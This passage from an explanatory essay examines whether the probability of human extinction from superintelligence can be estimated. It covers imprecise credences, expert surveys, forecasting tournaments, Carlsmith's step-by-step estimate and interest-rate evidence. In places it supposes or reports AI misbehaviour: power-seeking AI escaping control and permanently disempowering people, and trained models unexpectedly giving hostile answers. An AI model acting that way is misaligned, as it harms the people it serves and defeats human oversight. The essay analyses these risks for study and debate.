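If *p* is her credence in H, she should expect to gain 15 − 25*p* dollars from bet A and 25*p* − 10 from bet B. Anyone with an exact credence will accept at least one, because A looks good when *p* is below 0.6 and B looks good when it is above 0.4. But if her credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet looks good at some values in that range and bad at others, so it seems reasonable for her to refuse A, and then to refuse B as well. She would then get nothing, when accepting both bets would have guaranteed her $5.

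She could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were 45%, the middle of her range. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to require a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to require her to value a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45.

Several philosophers have defended ranges of probabilities. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* argues that at least one imprecise theory can satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement. According to the encyclopedia entry, Elga has since accepted that some rules for imprecise credences forbid refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) argues instead that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong.

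Another reply is that a problem with making choices needn't be a problem with the beliefs behind them. A person might be unable to compare a career in music with one in medicine, and someone could exploit that with a well-chosen series of offers. This wouldn't prove that one career is better for her or that the two are exactly equal.

The dispute matters for arguments about superintelligence. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Grilo 2026), a forum post about Elga's paper, dismisses the unawareness argument for cluelessness because it depends on imprecise credences. But even if Elga is right, the choice of probability could still be arbitrary. He says that a rational person must have some exact credence, though he allows that the same evidence may permit several. Two people could give extinction 2% and 90% without breaking his rule.

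### Why a range from 0 to 1 can never narrow

People who say that nothing can be known about the outcome might choose the widest possible range of probabilities, from 0 to 1, but starting with that range makes it impossible to learn from evidence.

Suppose we find evidence that is ten times as likely if superintelligence leads to extinction as it is if people survive. By Bayes' theorem, a credence of *p* in extinction becomes

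10*p* / (1 + 9*p*).

| Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 |

Every credence between 0 and 1 rises, but the range still runs from 0 to 1, because any final credence we choose can be reached from some starting credence. For example, someone who began at about 0.011 would end at 0.1. Even a hundred pieces of equally strong evidence wouldn't narrow the range. Excluding only 0 and 1 doesn't help, because credences as close to them as we like would remain. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

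Some evidence can even widen a range. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, a friend takes a claim you know nothing about and writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side of a fair coin. She writes the other on the tails side and paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is which. Before she tosses the coin, your credence in heads is 0.5. It lands with the claim facing up, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your credence in heads now has the same range as your credence in the claim, 0 to 1.

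The statistician Peter Walley accepted that people who start from complete ignorance will stay there, but pointed out that people who start close to it can still learn. Susanna Rinard argues that a range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to discard committee members who gave the evidence a very low probability. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance if superintelligence leads to extinction and a 5% chance otherwise. If we drop every member who gave the evidence less than a fifth of the highest probability any member gave it, only those who began at 0.11 or above will remain, and the new range will run from about 0.56 to 1. But probability theory provides no reason to use a fifth rather than a tenth.

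Each of these solutions requires a judgement that goes beyond the evidence, which troubles people who adopted ranges to respect the evidence. According to Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, they want the range to include every credence compatible with what we know. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma, in which following this rule prevents people from learning from new evidence, while ways of avoiding this problem seem to create new conflicts with the rule. Seamus Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that many imprecise credences nevertheless avoid this inertia, and that they are also less affected than exact ones by irrelevant differences in how somebody describes a problem.

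### How wide the range should be for superintelligence

Belief inertia is a strong reason not to use the full range of probabilities, from 0 to 1, for superintelligence, because no evidence can change that range. If people had to start with it on every question, they could never have learned that bread is nourishing or that smoking causes cancer. Someone who accepts these conclusions but insists on the full range for superintelligence needs to explain why this question is different. It is harder, and we have much less evidence, but that supports a wide range rather than the full one.

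We can test the ends of a range by comparing them with chances we understand. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row. Someone whose range goes down to 0 can't say that extinction after superintelligence is more likely than that. Yet killing everyone would require no new physics, and researchers have trained models that unexpectedly gave hostile answers. It's hard to see how anyone could know enough about superintelligence to be so sure of survival. Giving survival only one chance in a million would take just as much knowledge, since training does influence what AIs do and researchers have corrected some of its failures.

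These comparisons exclude only extreme opinions, but that is enough to make learning possible. If the range starts at one in a million, six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely under extinction, will raise the lower end to about 50%. Learning is faster from a narrower range. A forecaster who starts with a range of 1% to 90% would move to 9% to 99% after one such piece of evidence, or to 0.1% to 47% after an equally strong piece pointing towards survival.

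The choice of 1% and 90% is also partly arbitrary, and a critic can fairly ask why a forecaster who couldn't justify one number should be able to justify two. The best answer is probably that the ends of the range are imprecise. Few people can say exactly how many grains make a heap, but they know that three don't and a million do. Similarly, a forecaster may have no reason to prefer 1% to 2% as the lower end but still have good reasons to reject one in a million.

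This range is wide enough to include the views of many people who disagree about AI, but it rules out near-certainty of either survival or extinction. It also allows firmer conclusions about related claims. Every member of the committee must agree, for instance, that extinction from any cause is at least as likely as extinction from an engineered virus. They may also all agree that a particular safety test would reduce the danger, even if they disagree about how large the danger is.

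### Outcomes that depend on choices

Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, objects for a different reason to the question "What's your p(doom)?", which asks how likely someone thinks it is that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nielsen takes the risk seriously but thinks the question is badly misleading, because the outcome depends on choices people haven't made yet, which could make catastrophe almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the term after hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions couldn't change the answer.

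He also points out that a strong enough argument for the danger may lead people to avert it, making the forecast wrong. If someone in the early 1940s had found a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them.

An outcome that depends on choices can still be forecast. An election result depends entirely on choices, and pollsters predict it with some success. But a voter who is deciding whether to vote shouldn't look up the probability that she will. Nielsen's objection is strongest when the forecaster is one of the people who will decide the outcome.

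A forecaster can respond by giving a separate probability for each choice. Let *S* and *E* again stand for the building of a superintelligence and human extinction, and let *C* mean that developers agree on strict precautions and keep to them. Then

P(E | S) = P(E | S and C) × P(C | S) + P(E | S and not C) × P(not C | S).

Suppose two forecasters agree that extinction has a 5% chance if developers take certain precautions and a 40% chance if they don't. One thinks developers are 80% likely to take them, so her overall probability of extinction, or p(doom), is 12%. The other thinks they are only 20% likely to, so his is 33%. The forecasters disagree only about what developers will do, but a reader who saw just the two totals couldn't tell that.

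In a footnote, Nielsen writes that asking when superintelligence will arrive makes sense only if we assume something about human behaviour. He estimates that it will take a few years to a few decades, assuming no major disasters, especially restrictive policies or great change of attitude among the people building AI.

Forecasts that change behaviour are harder to get right, but they can still be correct. Suppose that publishing a 10% chance of catastrophe would make people complacent and raise the true chance to 35%, while publishing 40% would frighten them into reducing it to 20%. If the true chance falls at a constant rate between these points, a published figure of about 27% would still be correct after everyone had read it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a general argument of this kind in 1954. It assumes that small changes in the published figure produce only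 small changes in how people react. If a certain figure would set off a sudden panic or prompt a new law, there might be no figure that stayed correct once it was public.

Conditional forecasts still require judgement. Nobody can calculate the 5% or the 40% from past cases, and both figures could be wrong because of something nobody has considered. The precautions also need a precise description. "Developers are careful" is vague, whereas "no company trains a more capable model until outside inspectors have approved the last one" is a condition people could check and governments could try to bring about.

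## The probabilities people give, and whether they can be checked

Many people who work on AI give a probability of extinction, although nobody can calculate one. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% didn't seem unreasonable. He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

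smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that they don't represent the field.

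*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yampolskiy at 99.9%. This figure is a forecast of the outcome, so it doesn't contradict his proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. But it allows only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, which is very little for a subject he considers so unpredictable.

### What AI researchers answer in surveys

Survey respondents, at least, aren't chosen for their opinions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It analysed 352 responses from 2016, 738 from 2022, 2,778 from 2023 and 1,580 from December 2024. It did not publish the last set until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

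In one question, respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" on humanity. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median (middle) answers from 2016.

| Long-run effect | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
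| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 5% |

These add up to only 80% because the middle answer to each line can come from a different person, so the table isn't any one respondent's forecast. The figure for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2022, though AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that another team got 2% from a similar question.

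AI Impacts also asks directly how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. For example, if five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16%.

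In the latest survey, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that, across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. If two more respondents in every hundred had answered below 10%, the median would have been below 10%. Headlines about the doubling therefore exaggerate how much opinion changed.

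AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%. Researchers who worry about AI may have been either more or less willing to answer than others. The share of everyone contacted who would give 10% or more could be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the people who didn't answer would, to about 96%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't narrow the range from the response rate alone. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

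Who chooses to take part can make a very large difference to the answers. When researchers put a similar question to people attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median answer before the event was about 50%. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most to begin with. The question was also worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, which may explain some of the difference.

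A respondent's probability also doesn't reveal what they want done. Portfolio reports that 34% of respondents to the 2024 survey favoured faster progress than at present and 34% favoured slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

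### How much the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts found its largest wording effect in questions about dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing by 2042. Others, asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave a date of 2098. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation, so it's hard to see why the second date should be 56 years later. The gap had been even larger in 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as evidence that expert forecasts depend heavily on the question's framing.

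Extinction questions have the same weakness. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey asked about the risk in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome more believable, as the invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

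The choice between percentages and odds can matter far more. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. College graduates who answered in percentages gave AI a median 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, participants read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before completing the phrase "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

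titotal thinks people anchored their answers on the first numbers that came to mind. Lightning and lotteries suggest tiny probabilities, while a percentage suggests a whole number between 1 and 100. The experiment can't tell us which method is better, but at least one of the medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

Readers can also confuse forecasts of quite different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts run by researchers at MIT. The panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so an event that killed nobody could count. This 10% is therefore for a very different kind of event from Hubinger's.

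### A tournament to change people's minds

Surveys usually collect quick answers from people who don't have to defend them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted several months. The participants were experts on AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, who had earned that title by predicting mainly geopolitical events unusually well. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, which at first contained only experts or only superforecasters and later mixed the two. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The institute paid them for good forecasts and for persuading others.

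Their forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports them, were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and estimates also varied widely within each group. Months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement. According to the institute's own report, "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to differences in how people see the world, not just AI.

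Nobody could reward forecasters in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, so the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other participants would say and earned more the closer they came. If careful thought leads people towards the truth, the best way to predict what careful forecasters will say is to think carefully about the question yourself. In earlier tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

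The method works only if extra effort brings people closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. Either condition could fail here. Effort may not help if there is little evidence to find. Now that the first tournament's medians are public, a participant in a future one could start from 3% or 0.38% and expect others to do the same. Forecasts might then agree more closely without being more accurate.

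### What happened to the short-range forecasts

The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the ones that had been settled. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. The superforecasters had given that about a 2% chance by then, and the experts about 9%.

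The institute found no clear relationship between how accurate participants had been and how likely they thought extinction was, so we can't use their records to decide whose extinction forecasts to believe. Participants who were too slow to expect AI progress may not have underestimated the risk of extinction. The Olympiad result mainly shows that AI became capable sooner than they expected. It can raise someone's probability that a superintelligence will exist by 2100 without changing their view of what it would do.

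Since June 2025, the institute has run a panel whose members answer new sets of questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Portfolio cites their forecast that generative AI will assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with the public's median forecast of 10%. People will know by 2031 which was closer. A *Bloomberg* article on insider.gr calls the programme the best attempt its writers know of to forecast AI, partly because the institute measures accuracy over time. The institute can't do this for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check the results if extinction happened.

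### Three ways to justify a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in their essay on existential risk probabilities that governments shouldn't rely on such numbers at all. They accept that a unique event can have a probability in principle. Their complaint is about justification, which they think a forecaster can offer a sceptic in only three ways:

1. Induction. The forecaster counts how often something happened in similar past cases, known as a reference class.
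2. Deduction. The forecaster calculates the probability from a well-supported theory.
3. Subjective judgement. The forecaster gives no full explanation, but points to a record of earlier successes.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past events can't give us a reliable probability of extinction from AI. A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and its estimates might vary by only about 20% depending on which past data it uses. People have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

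Theory helps astronomers estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones should occur. They can then use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI research, governments and a superintelligence would affect one another.

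Even a large dataset may be a poor guide to events far bigger than any it includes. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of attacks fell in a regular way as the number of deaths rose. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years. He advises against taking this seriously, because the Earth's population is millions of times larger than the death toll of the worst attack in the data. If the number of attacks fell slightly more steeply beyond the range of the data, the probability could be a thousand times smaller.

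The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections is no sign of skill at forecasting alien landings. They think superforecasters' records are likewise no reason to trust their forecasts about superintelligence.

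They also give reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. In giving these reasons, they set aside biases that could make the estimates too low, saying that those who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers. titotal mentions one such bias, the tendency to assume that life will go on as it always has.

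### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Suppose one person gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trusting whichever person has the better record on other questions could fail, even if that record is very long, because exaggerating small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score.

In one thought experiment, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, and G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F and G answer different questions. How many forecasts would it take to show that F is better?

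The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave rain 80% scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22, if it rains, and ln 0.2, or about −1.61, if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better. If G's floor is ε, F's average advantage per forecast is about

ε²/4,

which is 0.000025 when ε is 0.01. It is so small because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and even there G usually loses very little.

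Luck has a much larger effect on the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the random error in an average over *N* forecasts is roughly √(0.1/*N*). It shrinks to the size of F's advantage only when

*N* = 0.1 / 0.000025² = 160 million.

This agrees with their answer, which is on the order of a hundred million. The Brier score, another common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. F's average advantage on it is about ε³/3, so the number rises to around a trillion.

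Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who consistently exaggerates small risks. That is too strong, because their numbers assume that the two forecasters being compared answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the effect of luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Looking only at the exaggerating forecaster's 1% forecasts would be quicker still. If the events really had a one-in-a-million chance, 300 of these forecasts would almost certainly pass without any of the events happening. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

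An examiner who asked enough questions could expose someone who says 1% about every far-fetched danger. But the questions would have to be about ordinary rare events, such as a particular bridge collapsing this year. Being right about bridges is hardly better evidence that someone can forecast what follows superintelligence than being right about elections is. Finding relevant practice questions is therefore a more serious problem than the mathematics of scoring.

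Underestimating a small risk can hurt a forecaster's score much more than overestimating it. Someone who gives an event no chance gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity if it happens, and no later success can make up for that. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters will report the higher end of their range. Strictly, the best report is the average. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%. That is still fifty times the lower figure, so even an honest forecast can be far above what the forecaster thinks the risk may well be.

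### Replies in defence of the numbers

Critics of these probabilities make forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay fairly asks how they can know this if the probabilities are so unreliable.

Numbers are clearer than words, as Alexander argued, and they also let other people find mistakes. Suppose someone says extinction from AI has a one-in-a-million chance. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times her stated total. If she had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" but that an attack would worry her, nobody would have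 noticed the inconsistency.

Defenders of forecasting add that changes in estimates are useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Forecasts of extinction might likewise reflect new evidence about AI sooner than public debate does. However, people could later check whether the rise in the Ukraine forecast had been justified.

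*The AI Risk Spectrum* grants that nobody has an objective probability of doom, but still regards expert estimates as important for setting priorities. The estimates can serve that purpose only if the experts know something relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants gave and found mostly speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

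None of these replies shows that an estimate of 3% is closer to the truth than 0.3% or 30%. A forecaster needs some basis beyond the opinion itself to show that.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the route to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them. The result was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. His argument concerns AI that can plan, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks. Such an AI might be much less capable than a superintelligence.

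*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition, adapts his steps and takes new probabilities from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Respondents assumed that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) would be invented, and they considered any date, not only dates before 2070. The survey also separated AI that escapes control from AI that people use to do harm.

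| Step, if the earlier ones happen | Carlsmith | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such an AI | 65% | Assumed |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic | Not included | 62.5% |
| It gets the opportunity to do enormous damage | 65% | 85.1% |
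| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 57.0% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| **All steps together** | **5%** | **18.7%** |

The first three steps are about technology, business and engineering, so people can collect evidence on them now. The later steps depend on what an AI would do with its opportunities and how well people could respond. Someone who thinks a superior mind is unpredictable would object to the probabilities for those later steps, and multiplying them by better-supported ones doesn't improve them. The method is useful because it shows where people disagree. Carlsmith and the survey respondents differ most about how hard it is to build a safe AI.

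Chains like this can give badly wrong estimates if the steps are related. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by dividing the contest into six stages and giving him a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and whatever helped him through one stage probably helped him through the next. Carlsmith correctly allows for such links by making the percentages conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to imagine a world where several unlikely things have already happened and to adjust their expectations fully.

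### Why the average can mislead

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives a headline figure of 1.6% but warns readers not to rely on it. It argues that "means are misleading" when people are very unsure about the probabilities of several steps that must all happen. A low probability at any one step makes the whole chain improbable, so most combinations of plausible values give a low risk. The essay concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

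A smaller example shows the effect. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5% because one of the eight possible worlds is very dangerous. In the other seven, the risk is 8.1% or less. Someone who knew only the average might make moderate preparations, which would be too much for most of these worlds and far too little for one. The essay's main recommendation is to find out which world we live in, for example by studying whether safe AI is hard to build, and this would be more useful than knowing the average.

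But it doesn't follow that people who study AI risk systematically overestimate it, as the essay also claims. Anyone who has to bet on a catastrophe in the example should still use 12.5%, since that is how often it would happen across the eight cases. Similarly, if we draw a value for each step independently from the survey answers and multiply them, the ordinary average of the results stays close to 18.7%. Getting 1.6% requires a kind of average that gives the most dangerous cases much less weight. That figure may describe a typical case well, but it isn't the probability of catastrophe.

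The result also depends on the steps being independent. If their probabilities were either all 90% or all 10%, perhaps because AI is either easy or hard to control, the average risk in the example would be 36.5% instead of 12.5%. According to the essay, its result holds only under specific assumptions about how the steps fit together, and the survey had faults, including that respondents understood "alignment" in different ways.

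### What past cases suggest

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, starts from precedents instead. He collected reference classes that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and calculated how often each had ended in disaster. These are some of his figures for a fifty-year period:

| Reference class | Range | Weighted average | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a more capable one arose | 0–67% | 6.69% | Animals may die out for reasons that don't apply here. |
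| Threatening inventions, judged by how often they caused human extinction | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | None has, so the answer depends on the starting assumption. |
| Products with serious defects | Near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | A faulty car is very unlike an AI with the wrong goals. |
| Current AI systems, judged by their chance of killing everyone | 0–0.104% | 0.0718% | It extends a few incidents enormously. |
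| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% | Asteroids don't plan. |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets starting probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

The row on inventions shows how much work an assumption can do. His rule for estimating the chance that the next threatening invention will cause extinction, after *n* earlier ones that didn't, amounts to

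0.5 / (*n* + 1).

Counting seven earlier inventions gives an extinction probability of about 6%, and counting 81 gives about 0.6%, so the estimate depends on whether one counts broad categories or individual devices. Another common rule, which starts by treating every possible extinction rate as equally likely, gives 1/(*n* + 2) for *n* earlier inventions, which would nearly double both figures. Neither count could include an invention that caused extinction, because nobody would be left to count it.

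Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are better than others, and that the exercise shows what a person must believe to reach a given number. For example, someone who expects extinction has to give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals. He recommends starting with the results and adjusting them for more specific arguments. He also cites Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the current case.

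His second set of figures may be more informative. He estimates that superhuman AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people, with averages of 16% to 26%, far above his averages for extinction. When more capable species or organisations have appeared, they have taken over much more often than they have wiped out everyone else. Unlike the figures for asteroids and faulty products, this record bears on what a superintelligence would do. But relying on it assumes that a superintelligence would resemble humans, companies or governments in the relevant ways, which is the point in dispute.

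### What interest rates could reveal

Interest rates offer another kind of evidence, because they reflect the expectations of people with money at stake. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would already be high. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, and even less if they expect to be dead. In either case, they would want to spend more and lend less, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

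A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, makes the point more exactly:

*r* = ρ + θ*g* + *m*.

Here ρ measures people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, the rate is 3% when people expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction. If they expect 10% growth instead, it rises to 11%. It also rises to 11% if they expect growth to stay at 2% but see an 8% yearly chance of extinction.

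High rates would therefore be a sign that investors expected either abundance or extinction, but wouldn't show which. Heavy government borrowing or companies raising money for data centres could also push rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish considered rates in 2023 too low for investors to be expecting either outcome within about thirty years. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later found that long-term American bond yields fell, on average, around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Growing expectations of abundance or extinction should have raised them.

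Markets can be wrong, and extinction is hard to bet on. Even a trader who is right to fear it, and bets that rates will rise, can profit only if others come to share her fears while there is still time to spend the money. Low rates also don't show what investors think a superintelligence would do. Investors who were sure that one would kill everybody would still buy thirty-year bonds if they didn't expect anyone to build it for a century.

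## How to argue and decide without an agreed probability

Surveys and interest rates don't settle how likely extinction is, but people still have to decide whether to build a superintelligence. Some argue that the decision doesn't require a probability. They start from the claim that nobody knows what would follow, but reach opposite conclusions.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, says the right response to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism". His argument runs roughly like this:

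1. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radically new technology.
2. So every specific forecast about AI, including extinction, is unlikely to come true.
3. The stable world that Americans have known is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option.
4. AI offers immense benefits, including help against other threats to humanity.
5. If the United States waits, China may take the lead, and no international agreement is available.
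6. So people should go ahead.

Cowen points out that when people began using printing and fossil fuels, nobody had much idea what they would bring. He thinks people were still right to go ahead with printing. He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replies that people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do about AI.

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). He accuses Cowen of reasoning that AI will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody could say what would happen, and that uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring. If someone listed a hundred ways the visit might end, and the aliens killed everyone in only one of them, the chance of dying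 wouldn't necessarily be 1%, because the outcomes needn't be equally likely or equally specific.

This is a good reply to step 2 because several unlikely routes to extinction can add up to a substantial risk. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that engineers don't need to know how nuclear power will change society to predict that a reactor design might melt down.

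However, Alexander's reply leaves out much of Cowen's argument. He quotes Cowen's remarks about distant possibilities, then skips to the conclusion that "we should take the plunge". He omits steps 3 to 5, in which Cowen compares AI with the alternatives instead of assuming that it is safe.

But those steps are forecasts too. Cowen expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and it's hard to see how he could know this if nobody can foresee them. The claim about international agreement is also open to dispute. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the dangers will become easier to see as AI improves. And even if the old stability is ending, we can still choose how to respond, and some choices may be much riskier than others.

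### The same ignorance as a reason to stop

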